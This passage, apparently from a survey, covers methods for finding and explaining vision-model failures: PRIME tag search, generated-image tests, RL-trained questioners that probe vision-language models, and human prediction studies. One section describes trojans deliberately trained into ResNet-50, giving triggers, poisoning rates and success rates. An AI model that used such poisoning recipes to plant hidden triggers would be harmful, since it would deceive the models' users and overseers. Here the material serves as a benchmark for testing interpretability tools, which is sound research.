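In one test with known answers, they removed most of the images of one kind of animal or object from a broader class, such as beavers from aquatic mammals. In 80% of classes, the lowest-scoring of five captions named the depleted kind, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. For weaknesses they had not created, they ranked test images by similarity to the hard caption and confirmed that accuracy was lower on the closest matches. As in the remedy for the zebra problem, they chose the description before counting the errors. However, CLIP both scored the captions and selected the matching images, so an error in how CLIP represents a phrase could affect both steps.

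Their chest X-ray results show that a description can fit a group of errors without identifying the cause. The network wrongly reported effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in 12.6% of X-rays that showed none. The linear classifier flagged mostly images in which the beam had passed from front to back. These made up 38% of the X-rays without effusion and 55% of the network's errors on them, so the error rate was about 18% on front-to-back images and 9% on the rest. As a failure rule, "front-to-back" therefore has decent recall but low precision. It may also be a proxy for another cause, because the alternative position usually gives a clearer image but requires the patient to be well enough to stand. The errors could come from the position itself, from blur, or from other signs of illness in weaker patients.

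### Tagging images before looking for errors

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, argue that methods of this kind describe a group too late, after it has been formed, when its images may share nothing that can be named. When they ran Domino on a network that recognises 17 kinds of animals, Domino's descriptions for groups of foxes included "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale". They blame the clustering, since images that are close together in CLIP's space don't always share properties that people would name. In a collection of celebrity portraits, two images with at least five attributes in common were farther apart than a random pair 34% of the time.

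PRIME starts with the words instead. A tagging model lists what it detects in every image, such as "grass", "zoo" or "walking". PRIME then tries every combination of up to four tags within each class and keeps those that meet three conditions:

- Enough images have all the tags (at least 30 in the animal experiment).
- Accuracy on those images is at least 30 percentage points below the class's overall accuracy.
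- Removing any tag raises accuracy by a set margin, which is 10 points for pairs, 5 for triples and 2.5 for sets of four.

An example shows why the order matters. Suppose 200 photographs of apes have the tags "black" and "branch" where they apply, and the network misclassifies 27 of the photographs.

| Tags present | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Black only | 50 | 5 | 10% |
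| Branch only | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| Black and branch | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The network errs on only 19 of the 90 photographs with branches (21%), but someone who starts with the 27 errors will see branches in 19 of them and may call the group "apes on branches". Averaging the errors and subtracting the class average, as Domino does within a cluster, would show that both tags are unusually common among the errors. It would not show whether each tag is associated with errors on its own or only in combination with the other, because averaging discards which tags occurred in the same photograph. A clustering method could still isolate the 12 photographs with both tags, but only if their embeddings are close together.

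PRIME directly measures accuracy on the combination, which is 40% for black apes with branches, compared with 86.5% for the whole class. Removing either tag raises accuracy to at least 76%, so PRIME keeps both. If every photograph with a branch also had the tag "tree", adding "tree" would not change accuracy, and the third condition would exclude that tag.

The real data for apes look similar. Overall accuracy on the class was 86.2% on the images that PRIME searched. Rezaei and colleagues then measured accuracy on images that had played no part in the search:

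| Tags | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Black | 73.2% |
| Hang | 70.1% |
| Branch | 69.2% |
| Hang, branch | 56.3% |
| Hang, black | 56.3% |
| Branch, black | 54.7% |
| Hang, branch, black | 41.2% |

The test on new images is essential because a class with 100 tags has about four million combinations of up to four tags, and some will have low accuracy by chance. PRIME found 132 groups across the 17 classes, and for 86% of them, accuracy on new images was still at least 25 points below the class's overall accuracy. For groups with three tags, the drop on new images averaged 26.8 points, slightly below the 30-point minimum the search had required.

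Tagging mistakes also make the descriptions less accurate. When Rezaei and colleagues checked 100 butterfly photographs by hand, about 87% of the tags were right, and the tagger had found about 82% of the tags that applied. If these figures hold for other animals and the mistakes are independent, only about two-thirds of the images in a three-tag group have all three properties (0.87³ ≈ 0.66). A tag may also describe something other than the animal. "Black" may refer to a shadow behind a brown ape, so the researchers avoid turning tags into sentences such as "a black ape hanging from a branch" when they describe a group.

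Some of PRIME's groups may reflect errors in the dataset. For the class "cat", the network scored 28.6% on images tagged "tiger" and "walk" and 50% on those tagged "zoo". Cats in zoos are unlikely to be house cats, so the network may have been right to reject the label. A reader can suspect this from the tags alone, which is an advantage over a description such as "oil shale", but a person still has to check the photographs.

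### Writing a description and testing it

All these methods are limited to the images someone has already collected, and within those images, apes that hang from branches may also be farther away or in worse light. An image generator makes it possible to test a description on as many new images as necessary. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, search for a description $z$ that raises the error rate above the baseline for its class:

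$$P\big(f(x) \neq y \mid z, y\big) > P\big(f(x) \neq y \mid y\big)$$

They tested ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, on pictures from Imagen, a model that draws images from text. For three classes, they also chose a wrong class to investigate. The search for flies that the network classifies as bees went as follows:

1. They had Imagen draw "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" until ResNet-50 had classified 20 of the pictures as bees. This took about 1.4 million pictures, so the baseline rate for this mistake was 0.0014%.
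2. They grouped similar misclassified pictures and used Flamingo, a model that writes captions, to describe them. One caption mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background.
3. They gave the caption back to Imagen as a prompt and measured the error rate on the new pictures.
4. They tested each sentence of the caption on its own, then removed adjectives such as "yellow" from the most promising one. This left "it is on a flower".
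5. They generated about 2,800 pictures of flies on flowers before 20 became "bees", a rate of 0.72%.

The table also gives the rate of all serious errors. The researchers counted an error as serious only if none of the network's top three guesses was the right class or a closely related one.

| Class | Words added | All serious errors | Wrong class investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | "the background is green" | 0.11% → 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
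| Fly | "it is on a flower" | 0.48% → 4.11% | Bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish | "it is in a net" | 0.93% → 6.31% | Chain-link fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |

Adding the flower made the network 497 times as likely to mistake a fly for a bee. The ratio is so large mainly because the network very rarely made this mistake without the flower. It made no serious error on about 96% of flies on flowers, so someone who predicted a serious error on such a picture would nearly always be wrong. Each rate for a particular wrong class is also based on only 20 pictures, so the ratio could easily be a third higher or lower.

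Other descriptions came much closer to predicting individual errors. Under a looser definition that considered only its first guess, the network classified 75% of white envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls, compared with 1% of ordinary envelopes. It classified 42% of white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs, compared with 5% of feather boas in general.

Testing the sentences one by one has an advantage over naming a group. A caption may mention both a flower and a blurred background when only one of them matters, and generating pictures for each shows which. The rejected sentences also serve as a rough control for the effect of adding any words to the prompt, though pictures of flies on leaves or on a plate would be a better control for the flower.

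The search can still miss descriptions that cause more errors. It found a green background for Persian cats, but when Wiles and colleagues tried "it is walking in the snow" by hand, the rate of serious errors rose to 8.15%. The captions may also omit the important detail. Flamingo described the colour and antennae of one crayfish that the network classified as a chain-link fence, but Imagen would not have recreated the failure from that description.

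### Faults in the generated images

Generated images can be much easier to classify than photographs. On ImageNet's test images, the same network misclassified 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish, which is 17 to 145 times its baseline error rates on Imagen's images. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen generates more typical examples of each class. Tests on its images can therefore show that flowers make errors more likely, but not how often the network would err on photographs.

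A generator can also draw the wrong thing. In 2,000 pictures across 200 classes, 1.45% showed something from a different family. That is higher than the baseline rate of serious errors for any of the three classes in the table, so some of the apparent errors may be correct answers about wrong pictures. The risk is greater with more complicated prompts. When the prompt asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, one picture showed the lemon but no saltshaker. Another discovered description, which adds "there are seats in the foreground" to an airliner, raised the rate of "minibus" answers from 0.16% to 3.05%. It may well produce pictures of a cabin, which a person might not recognise as an airliner either. With a crayfish in a net, it is also unclear whether naming the net is an error, since the picture does contain netting and the network has to give a single answer.

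Even when the generator draws the right object, it may make changes that aren't in the prompt. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue in nature, but 9 of the 100 generated crayfish pictures that Wiles and colleagues inspected contained a blue one. Putting a flower in the prompt could have similar side effects. Imagen learned from pictures and captions on the web, where many insects on flowers are bees, so when it draws a fly on a flower, it might add stripes or a furry body. The network would then be responding to the insect's appearance rather than the flower, and a real housefly on a flower wouldn't be misclassified. To check this, one could crop the flowers out of the pictures and ask people who haven't seen the prompts whether each insect is a fly or a bee.

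Wiles and colleagues looked for such faults by repeating the test with 30 images per description from other sources. With DALL·E 2, the network classified nine of the flies on flowers as bees, but none of the ordinary flies. A difference this large would be very unlikely if flowers had no effect. With Stable Diffusion, adding the flower raised the number of failures only from one to two, but adding the net to the crayfish raised it from four to 16. These tests reduce the risk that a description depends on a quirk of Imagen, but they can't rule out associations that all three generators learned from similar web data.

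Wiles and colleagues also used photographs from Google Image Search. With the added words, the number of flies classified as bees rose from zero to two, and the number of crayfish classified as chain-link fences rose from zero to four. If flowers made no difference, both misclassified flies would still be in the flower group about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence. In a larger test with up to 100 photographs per description, the result for robins was clearer. The networks classified about 1% of robins as hummingbirds, and about 10% of robins in flight. But for 30 of the 36 pairs of classes in that test, the predicted mistake never occurred, with or without the added words. Wiles and colleagues think the samples were too small to show it.

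Other groups used generated images to check descriptions they had found by other means, and their choice of comparison affects the results. Jain and colleagues generated hard, easy and neutral pictures. The neutral ones were based on the general caption for each class and give a baseline error rate for generated pictures. Rezaei and colleagues first adapted their generator to the classifier's training data, which should make the pictures more comparable with ordinary ones. But they compared the failure groups with groups on which the classifier had scored 100%, so the gap they found is larger than that between hard and average images.

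Selecting images that a classifier gets wrong may also select for the generator's faults. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) found that generators produce distorted images even from ordinary random starting values, and that nearby starting values give similar distortions. If a classifier errs more often on distorted images, they will make up a larger share of the errors a search collects than of the generator's overall output.

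### Editing and retrieving photographs

Editing an existing photograph requires the generator to add less new content than creating a whole image. *LANCE* (2023) uses a language model to alter one part of a real image's caption, then uses an image editor to change the photograph to match. The editor first works out how the generator could have produced the original, which helps to preserve the parts that the caption doesn't describe. Each edited image is paired with its original, so comparing them is closer to testing a real change $T$ than comparing two sets of unrelated pictures.

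The editing process may itself cause errors, so the natural control is to pass the photograph through the editor with its caption unchanged. If the new caption adds snow, someone would still have to check that the animal in each edited image is still of its original class, and that the editor added the snow without changing the animal's coat.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) presents AdaVision, a system that retrieves existing images matching a topic instead of generating them. Once it finds a few errors, it combines the topic with those images to look for more like them. Over 100 retrievals on each of 12 topics, it found more failures than a search that used the topic alone, and user studies indicated that it helped people find coherent weaknesses in advanced models. The images don't have a generator's faults, but the number of failures is a poor estimate of the topic's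 error rate because the search favors images that resemble earlier failures.

### Searching with questions instead of images

More recent systems use one vision-language model to look for weaknesses in another, but some of them vary the question and leave the image alone. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train a model called the questioner by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It looks at an image and writes questions that the target model might get wrong. A third model, the verifier, decides whether each question is valid and whether the target's answer is correct. The reward for a question is

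$$R = \lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}} + \delta_{\text{wording}})\,V\,(1 - C) - \lambda_2\,(1 - V)$$

$V$ is 1 for a valid question and $C$ is 1 for a correct answer, so the questioner earns a reward only when a valid question gets a wrong answer. The two $\delta$ terms increase the reward for questions that differ in meaning from earlier successful ones about the same image, or that start with less common words. The last term penalises invalid questions.

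On 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the target model answered 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions incorrectly, compared with 39.9% for the best method without reinforcement learning. The trained questioner's questions also required 126 distinct skills, such as reading signs or comparing parts of objects, while the other methods' questions required at most 109. This figure is a count of the skills required, not of failures, and it rose from 78 with one question per image to 137 with four.

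Without the $\delta$ terms, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner relied on a few templates, such as questions that begin with "How many". The reported rates depend on an automated judge, which agreed with human raters only 75% of the time about whether an answer was correct. A long question that identifies an object by its position relative to several others may confuse the judge or the raters as well as the target model.

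Asking a new question about an unchanged photograph doesn't show which changes to the image would cause an error. For example, three target models of increasing size answered 59.6%, 48.6% and 40.7% of questions about traffic signs incorrectly. These results suggest a weakness that persists in larger models, but they don't show whether it comes from small signs, glare or an oblique view. They also aren't baseline error rates, because the questioner selected the questions for their difficulty. To test whether one of these features causes the errors, an engineer could ask the same question about versions of the photograph that differ only in the size of the sign or the lighting.

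Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *VisionPsy-Nano*, use a similar search to repair a small model designed for phones. A larger teacher model asks it questions, judges the answers, and groups the failures into a written catalogue of weaknesses, which guides the next round. To decide which collection of images to draw from, the system uses the probability

$$p_s \propto \frac{0.35}{|S|} + 0.65\,\hat{r}_s$$

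where $|S|$ is the number of collections and $\hat{r}_s$ is the failure rate so far on collection $s$. The first term ensures that the search keeps returning to collections on which the model has done well. The researchers started the catalogue with their own guesses about the model's weaknesses. The teacher eventually rewrote all of them and added categories they had not anticipated, including meaningless arithmetic.

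In all four areas measured, training on examples aimed at the diagnosed failures improved the small model more than training on the same amount of general data. This is some evidence that the diagnoses identify real weaknesses. However, the teacher also helped write and check the targeted examples, so part of the improvement may come from better training data rather than from accurate diagnoses.

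## Whether the explanations hold for new images, new models and human readers

Improvement after retraining is only indirect evidence that the diagnosis was right. Researchers can test an explanation more directly by checking whether it correctly predicts errors on images that weren't used to find it, whether it holds for another model or a retrained one, and whether readers can use it to foresee errors. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, "This network often misclassifies black apes on branches" may be true of new photographs but false of the next network. Readers will also make wrong predictions if they think "black" describes the ape's fur when the tag referred to a shadow.

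### New images

Several of the methods described so far produce explanations that hold at least partly for new images. For most of PRIME's tag combinations, accuracy was still much lower on new images with those tags. For most of the driving-scene rules, newly generated scenes that fit the rule had a higher error rate, although the rules matched few of the failures. SNAFUE's success rates are harder to interpret because the researchers appear to have chosen and scored the patches on the same photographs.

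*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* compares AdaVision with Domino on two ImageNet classifiers, ViT-H/14 and ResNet-50. In AdaVision, a person explores topics by retrieving images, while Domino clusters errors that a network has already made. AdaVision's topics had much higher failure rates than a generic description of the same class, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Domino's descriptions had failure rates close to that baseline. The paper suggests that when a strong network makes few errors on ordinary test images, those errors may have nothing in common for a clustering method to find. AdaVision's users also check how the model behaves on more images from a topic and then refine the topic, so the final topics have already passed some informal testing.

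Researchers can sometimes predict a classifier's weaknesses without using any images. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) tests classifiers on phrases instead of photographs, which is possible with models like CLIP. Accuracy on phrases describing a group correlated strongly with accuracy on images of that group. A bird classifier did worst on phrases describing waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and images confirmed both weaknesses. However, this dataset is known for its misleading backgrounds, so the test was easier than finding a weakness nobody suspected.

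### Other models

An explanation is more likely to carry over to another model if it describes images that are hard for any model. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, had annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class. The annotators marked which of 16 factors made the image different, such as pose, lighting or an object in the way. For each model and factor, the researchers then calculated

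$$\text{Error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1 - \text{overall accuracy}} = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

A ratio of 2 means the model errs twice as often on images with that factor as on average. ViT, a widely used classifier, was 84% accurate overall, so it erred on 16% of images. Its ratios for unusual texture, hidden objects and unusual subcategories (such as a rare breed) were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it erred on about a third of these images. A rule that predicts failure whenever an image has unusual texture would therefore have a precision of about 33%.

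Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found similar patterns across 2,200 models, regardless of architecture or training method. Most models struggled with texture, subcategory, shape, objects blocked by others and scenes with several objects. They did comparatively well when the image differed in pose, brightness or background. But the models' accuracy on each factor closely matched the accuracy of ImageNet's labels, which contain mistakes. If many images with unusual textures have wrong labels, every good model will seem to fail on them.

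Narrower descriptions don't always transfer as well between models. *HiBug2* (2025) divides images into groups by their attributes and compares the worst-performing 10% of groups across models. The average overlap was 86% among four object detectors and 73% among models that estimate a person's pose, but only 31% among three image classifiers. If the overlap is the share of groups that appear on both lists, chance would give 10%. The three classifiers, ResNet18, CLIP and BLIP, were trained on very different data, so 31% may understate the overlap between classifiers trained on the same images.

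Two of the methods that describe failures in words also found failures that transferred to other models. AdaVision's users searched for topics only on ViT-H/14, but ResNet-50 also had high failure rates on the topics they found. Wiles and colleagues found that generated images that fooled one network often fooled networks with other architectures, although larger versions of a network seemed more robust.

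### Shared failure types in vision-language models

More recent evidence comes from Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*. They put 17,056 questions about natural images to three small commercial models: GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Each model answered each question three times, and the researchers counted an error only if all three answers were wrong. They measured how far two models' sets of errors, $A$ and $B$, overlap:

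$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap was between 0.32 and 0.37 for every pair. If two models make the same number of errors, an overlap of 0.35 means each shares about 52% of its errors with the other. If two models each erred independently on 20% of questions, their overlap would be only about 0.11.

Hou and colleagues also sorted the errors into 12 types, such as counting, spatial relations, misread text and missing knowledge. When two models both got a question wrong, their errors were of the same type 71% to 76% of the time. The question often determines the type, which makes this agreement less impressive. Nearly any wrong answer to "How many dogs are there?" will be a counting error, whichever model gives it and whatever in the picture misled that model. A single model, GPT-5, also assigned all the types, and it was given the question and the correct answer.

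The researchers then trained a small network to predict the target models' errors from the image and question, without using those models' answers. Its input was the internal activity of a fourth model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and measures of that model's uncertainty.

| Target model | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Correct type among top two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 41% | 76% | 73% |
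| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.81 | 36% | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.79 | 25% | 67% | 78% |

AUROC is the probability that a question the model gets wrong receives a higher risk score than one it gets right, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictor caught most of the errors, but between 59% and 75% of its warnings were false alarms. Its accuracy at predicting the type also benefits from some types being much more common than others. For GPT-5 Nano, the predictor's first guess was right 66% of the time, but its accuracy was only 31% when every type counted equally.

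These forecasts are useful for deciding which answers to check, but they aren't operational explanations, because the 12 types are much coarser than a visual change. "Spatial relation", for example, doesn't specify a change $T$, so an engineer can't use it to predict whether the error would disappear if the camera moved closer or the light improved.

Hou and colleagues found that the type of error alone wasn't much use to the models either. Telling Claude 4.5 Haiku which type of error it was about to make lowered its accuracy from 78.3% to 76.2%. The same information raised Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy from 82.9% to 85.2% and barely changed GPT-5 Nano's. Specific hints worked better. The researchers trained a small model to write a hint for each question, such as how to distinguish two plausible answers, without giving the answer away. These hints raised Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy to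 84.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's to 90.6%.

The same hint writer also corrected 28% to 44% of the errors of five models that had played no part in its training, which suggests that these models share some weaknesses. However, it turned 2.3% to 7.0% of their correct answers into wrong ones. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 91% of questions correctly without hints, so the change in its accuracy was

$$0.09 \times 37.9\% - 0.91 \times 3.1\% \approx 0.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

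### Updated models

When a company replaces a model, explanations found on the old version may no longer apply. Researchers who study updates count negative flips, which are images that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate over $N$ images as

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big\{f_{\text{new}}(x_i) \neq y_i \text{ and } f_{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i\big\}$$

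Suppose the old model errs on 100 of 1,000 images and the new one on 80. The new model may have fixed 60 of the old errors and made 40 new ones, and those 40 give a negative flip rate of 4%. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a more accurate model can err on different images even if it learned from the same data, and that an update can make a model less robust to adversarial examples. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips typically occur near the boundaries between classes, where a small shift in the boundary can change the answer.

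The negative flip rate tracks individual images, so it doesn't show whether a description of failures still holds for a new model. The error rate on black apes with branches might stay at 60% even if the new model fails on different photographs of them. The description would then still be accurate, but a saved list of failures would be out of date. The error rate on this group could also drop to the class average while overall accuracy barely changes. To check whether the description still holds, an engineer has to keep it, run the new model on images that fit it, and measure the baseline error rate again.

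Fixing one weakness can also make another worse. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that training on images with randomly altered colours made models more robust to differences in colour and brightness, but less robust to differences in pose. An engineer who uses this method to fix a lighting problem should therefore retest the model on unusual viewpoints.

### Flaws with a known answer

It is hard to prove that a description of a natural weakness is wrong, because nobody knows the right one. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, got around this with trojans, which are flaws that researchers deliberately train into a model. They took ResNet-50 and continued its training on data that included three kinds of tampering:

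- For patch trojans, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, into 1 in 3,000 images and gave those images a wrong label. They varied the patch's colours and blurred its edges so that the network wouldn't simply learn to detect a sharp border.
- For style trojans, they redrew 1 in 3,000 images in the style of another picture, such as a close-up of elephant skin, and changed the label.
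- For natural-feature trojans, they left the images alone and changed the labels of about 1 in 1,500 images, choosing ones that already contained a particular object, such as a fork.

They picked the wrong classes at random. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

| Kind | Trigger | Source class | Wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
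| Patch | Clownfish | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Patch | Green star | Wallet | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Patch | Strawberry | Red wolf | Goose | 92.0% |
| Style | Jaguar | Any | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Style | Elephant skin | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Style | Jellybeans | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Style | Wood grain | Ladle | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Natural feature | Fork | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Natural feature | Apple | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
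| Natural feature | Sandwich | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Natural feature | Donut | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

Each row is a complete operational explanation, with a change or condition, a set of images and an error rate. The researchers caused each flaw themselves, so they know the explanation is true and can check whether a method leads people to it.

They tested nine methods of synthesising a trigger without access to any images in which it causes the error:

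- TABOR, a tool originally designed to recover trojan triggers
- Four versions of feature visualisation, which generates pictures that strongly activate a chosen unit of the network
- Adversarial patches that a search optimises without an image generator
- The feature-level adversaries from Casper's earlier work
- A new version that retrains the image generator to produce many such adversaries
- SNAFUE

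Each method produced 100 pictures per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. They then surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning.

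SNAFUE, one version of feature visualisation and both kinds of generator-based adversary did best, but none of them led people to the right trigger more than 50% of the time. If people who don't recognise a trigger guess at random, a score of 50% means only about 43% recognised it. TABOR and the two versions of feature visualisation that build pictures from wave patterns did not convincingly succeed. No method succeeded on the style trojans. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods gave the best overall result, but not by a statistically significant margin.

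Pictures of units inside the network helped less than pictures of the output unit for the wrong class. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network recognises a trigger through the combined activity of many units, and that pictures of single units often show features that have little to do with the trigger. In a separate test of SNAFUE, they added the four true patch triggers to its pool of natural images. SNAFUE returned the true trigger among its top ten images for only two of the four.

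Casper and colleagues caution that trojans may be much easier to find than natural flaws because training creates a very strong link between the trigger and the wrong class. The success rates support this, as most of the patch and style trojans work over 90% of the time, whereas putting a fly on a flower made ResNet-50 classify the image as "bee" only 0.72% of the time in Wiles and colleagues' tests. The test was also easier than real debugging because participants chose from a list of options and the researchers already knew which wrong class to target. Someone who knew nothing about the flaw would have to consider 1,000 possible wrong classes, or nearly a million pairs of source and target classes.

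Trojans may be harder than natural errors in one respect, though. Natural errors often involve similar classes, so a person can guess that a model might mistake a red wolf for another canine. They would have no reason to guess that a strawberry in the image makes the model label the wolf a goose. With only 12 trojans and one question format, the benchmark is better evidence of which methods are promising than of how often they would succeed in practice.

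Another way to get known answers is to have experts label real failures. *GH-ESD* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which experts marked groups of errors made by several object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. These errors are more realistic than trojans, but the experts could be wrong about what caused them.

How well a method does also depends on the score used. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours homogeneity, which is high when nearly all the images in a proposed group belong to the same known group. A method can score well on homogeneity by returning many tiny groups that each match only a few of the errors. The alternative, completeness, is high when a method keeps the whole known group together, but this can hide distinct problems within the group. For example, a classifier may misclassify young blond men and blond men with rosy cheeks for different reasons.

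### Heat maps against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on an easier task than discovering the trigger. Each image already contained a patch trigger, and the map only had to highlight it. They used 100 images and two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and the patch's true position. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and has no information about the network.

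Only one method, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the network's output changes. Five other methods did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, but the remaining ten did not. Occlusion's success may not extend to other flaws, since it is known to work poorly on very small features, very large ones and combinations of several features.

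This result helps explain why people find it hard to predict errors from heat maps. A map that mostly shows edges will look plausible whether or not it reflects what the network uses.

### People who judge or predict the model's answers

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether explanations help people recognise a classifier's mistakes. They showed 320 members of the public an image with the classifier ResNet-34's answer and confidence, and asked whether the answer was right. Some participants saw only this. Others also saw a heat map made by GradCAM or extremal perturbation, or a map from a separate program that highlights the most noticeable object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training images from the class the classifier had chosen.

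Each participant answered 30 scored questions about either ImageNet's varied classes or 120 dog breeds. The network had classified a third of the images correctly and misclassified another third, and the last third were adversarial examples made with small changes to the pixels.

| What participants saw | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
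| GradCAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar training images helped people the most on ImageNet, but on dog breeds both these images and the extremal perturbation maps made people significantly less accurate. The network was wrong on two-thirds of the images, so someone who always answered "wrong" would have scored about 67%, higher than any group achieved on dogs. Participants didn't know this proportion, but their lower scores show how readily they accepted the network's wrong answers. With adversarial images of dogs, any explanation tended to make participants more likely to agree with the network. The heat maps highlighted large parts of the dog's body without showing which detail mattered, and the training images often showed a nearly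 identical breed.

Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for natural images to match how often each kind occurs in the original dataset. On ImageNet, people who saw heat maps were then up to 88.8% accurate, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence score. An automatic rule that accepted any answer above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. Every kind of map raised accuracy by about 6 to 8 points over this rule, including the one that didn't depend on the classifier. So some of the benefit probably comes from drawing people's attention to the main object rather than from explaining the network.

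In a smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers, those who saw similar images were right on 138 of 180 trials (77%), and those who saw GradCAM maps were right on 102 of 150 (68%). This difference could be due to chance.

Participants in these tests judged an answer they could already see, whereas those in the study by Colin and colleagues had to predict it. They trained in three rounds of five images and were tested on seven new images after each round. In the task with huskies and wolves, accuracy rose from 77.6% after the first round to 84.1% after the third for people who trained with GradCAM maps, and from 55.7% to 62.9% for those who trained without maps. In the task with two kinds of fox, people without maps scored 58.8% after both the first and third rounds, and the groups with maps finished between 54.1% and 62.6%, so seeing more examples didn't make the errors predictable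 either.

Colin and colleagues, like Nguyen and colleagues, included a control map that had nothing to do with the network. It didn't help people tell huskies from wolves, so the real maps weren't working just by making people pay more attention. In a third task, telling apart the leaves of two plant families, the real maps helped a little. The researchers then measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task. The maps helped less when the regions looked more similar, which fits the researchers' suggestion that people need to know what the network detected and not only where. However, this correlation rests on just three tasks.

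People can also predict some errors without any explanation. In eight experiments with five sets of adversarial images, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) asked people to "think like a machine" and pick the label that a network had given each image. They could anticipate the network's answers, even for images produced by a search only to fool a machine. Any test of an explanation therefore needs a group that doesn't see it, since some correct predictions will come from intuition. However, the participants knew that a machine had already labelled these images, so the experiments don't show that people could have foreseen which images would fool it.

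Asking people whether they like an explanation cannot replace such a test. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) examined five explanation methods for models that classify text and tables, and found that users' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them forecast the model's output. Because tests with people are expensive, *ConSim* (2025) uses a language model instead. The language model receives a description of the task, the explanation, and examples of the tested model's answers, then predicts that model's answers on new samples. This makes it practical to compare many explanations, but the results may not apply to people. When Casper and colleagues had CLIP answer their trojan survey, it was less accurate and less consistent than the human participants.

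These prediction studies mostly test heat maps and similar images, not written failure rules. Rules should be tested with a different question, because people who predict "right" or "wrong" for each image can gain little from even a good rule. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, always predicting "right" is correct 90% of the time. Predicting "wrong" only for the 50 images that match the rule, which has 80% precision, raises this to 93%. If the model gets fewer than half of the matching images wrong, as it does for flies on flowers, "right" remains the best guess for every image, and the rule can't improve the score at all. It would be more informative to show people two photographs and ask which one the model is more likely to get wrong.

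## Whether the explanations hold in the physical world

Nearly all the tests described so far gave the model an image file. A model in use gets its images from a camera, which never records exactly the pixel values that a search found. An explanation that holds on new image files can therefore still give wrong predictions about real scenes.

### From a digital image to a camera image

Suppose someone prints an altered image and photographs the print with a phone. The printer can reproduce only some colours, and those imperfectly. A lens slightly out of focus spreads each point of light over several pixels, and camera movement smears the picture. The exposure setting makes the whole photograph brighter or darker, and areas too bright for the sensor come out plain white. The sensor adds random noise, and the phone then compresses the file, usually by discarding fine detail.

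Distance and angle also matter. When a camera moves from 5 feet to 40 feet away, a sign's width in the photograph shrinks to an eighth and its area to a sixty-fourth. Viewing a flat sign from 60 degrees to the side roughly halves its apparent width.

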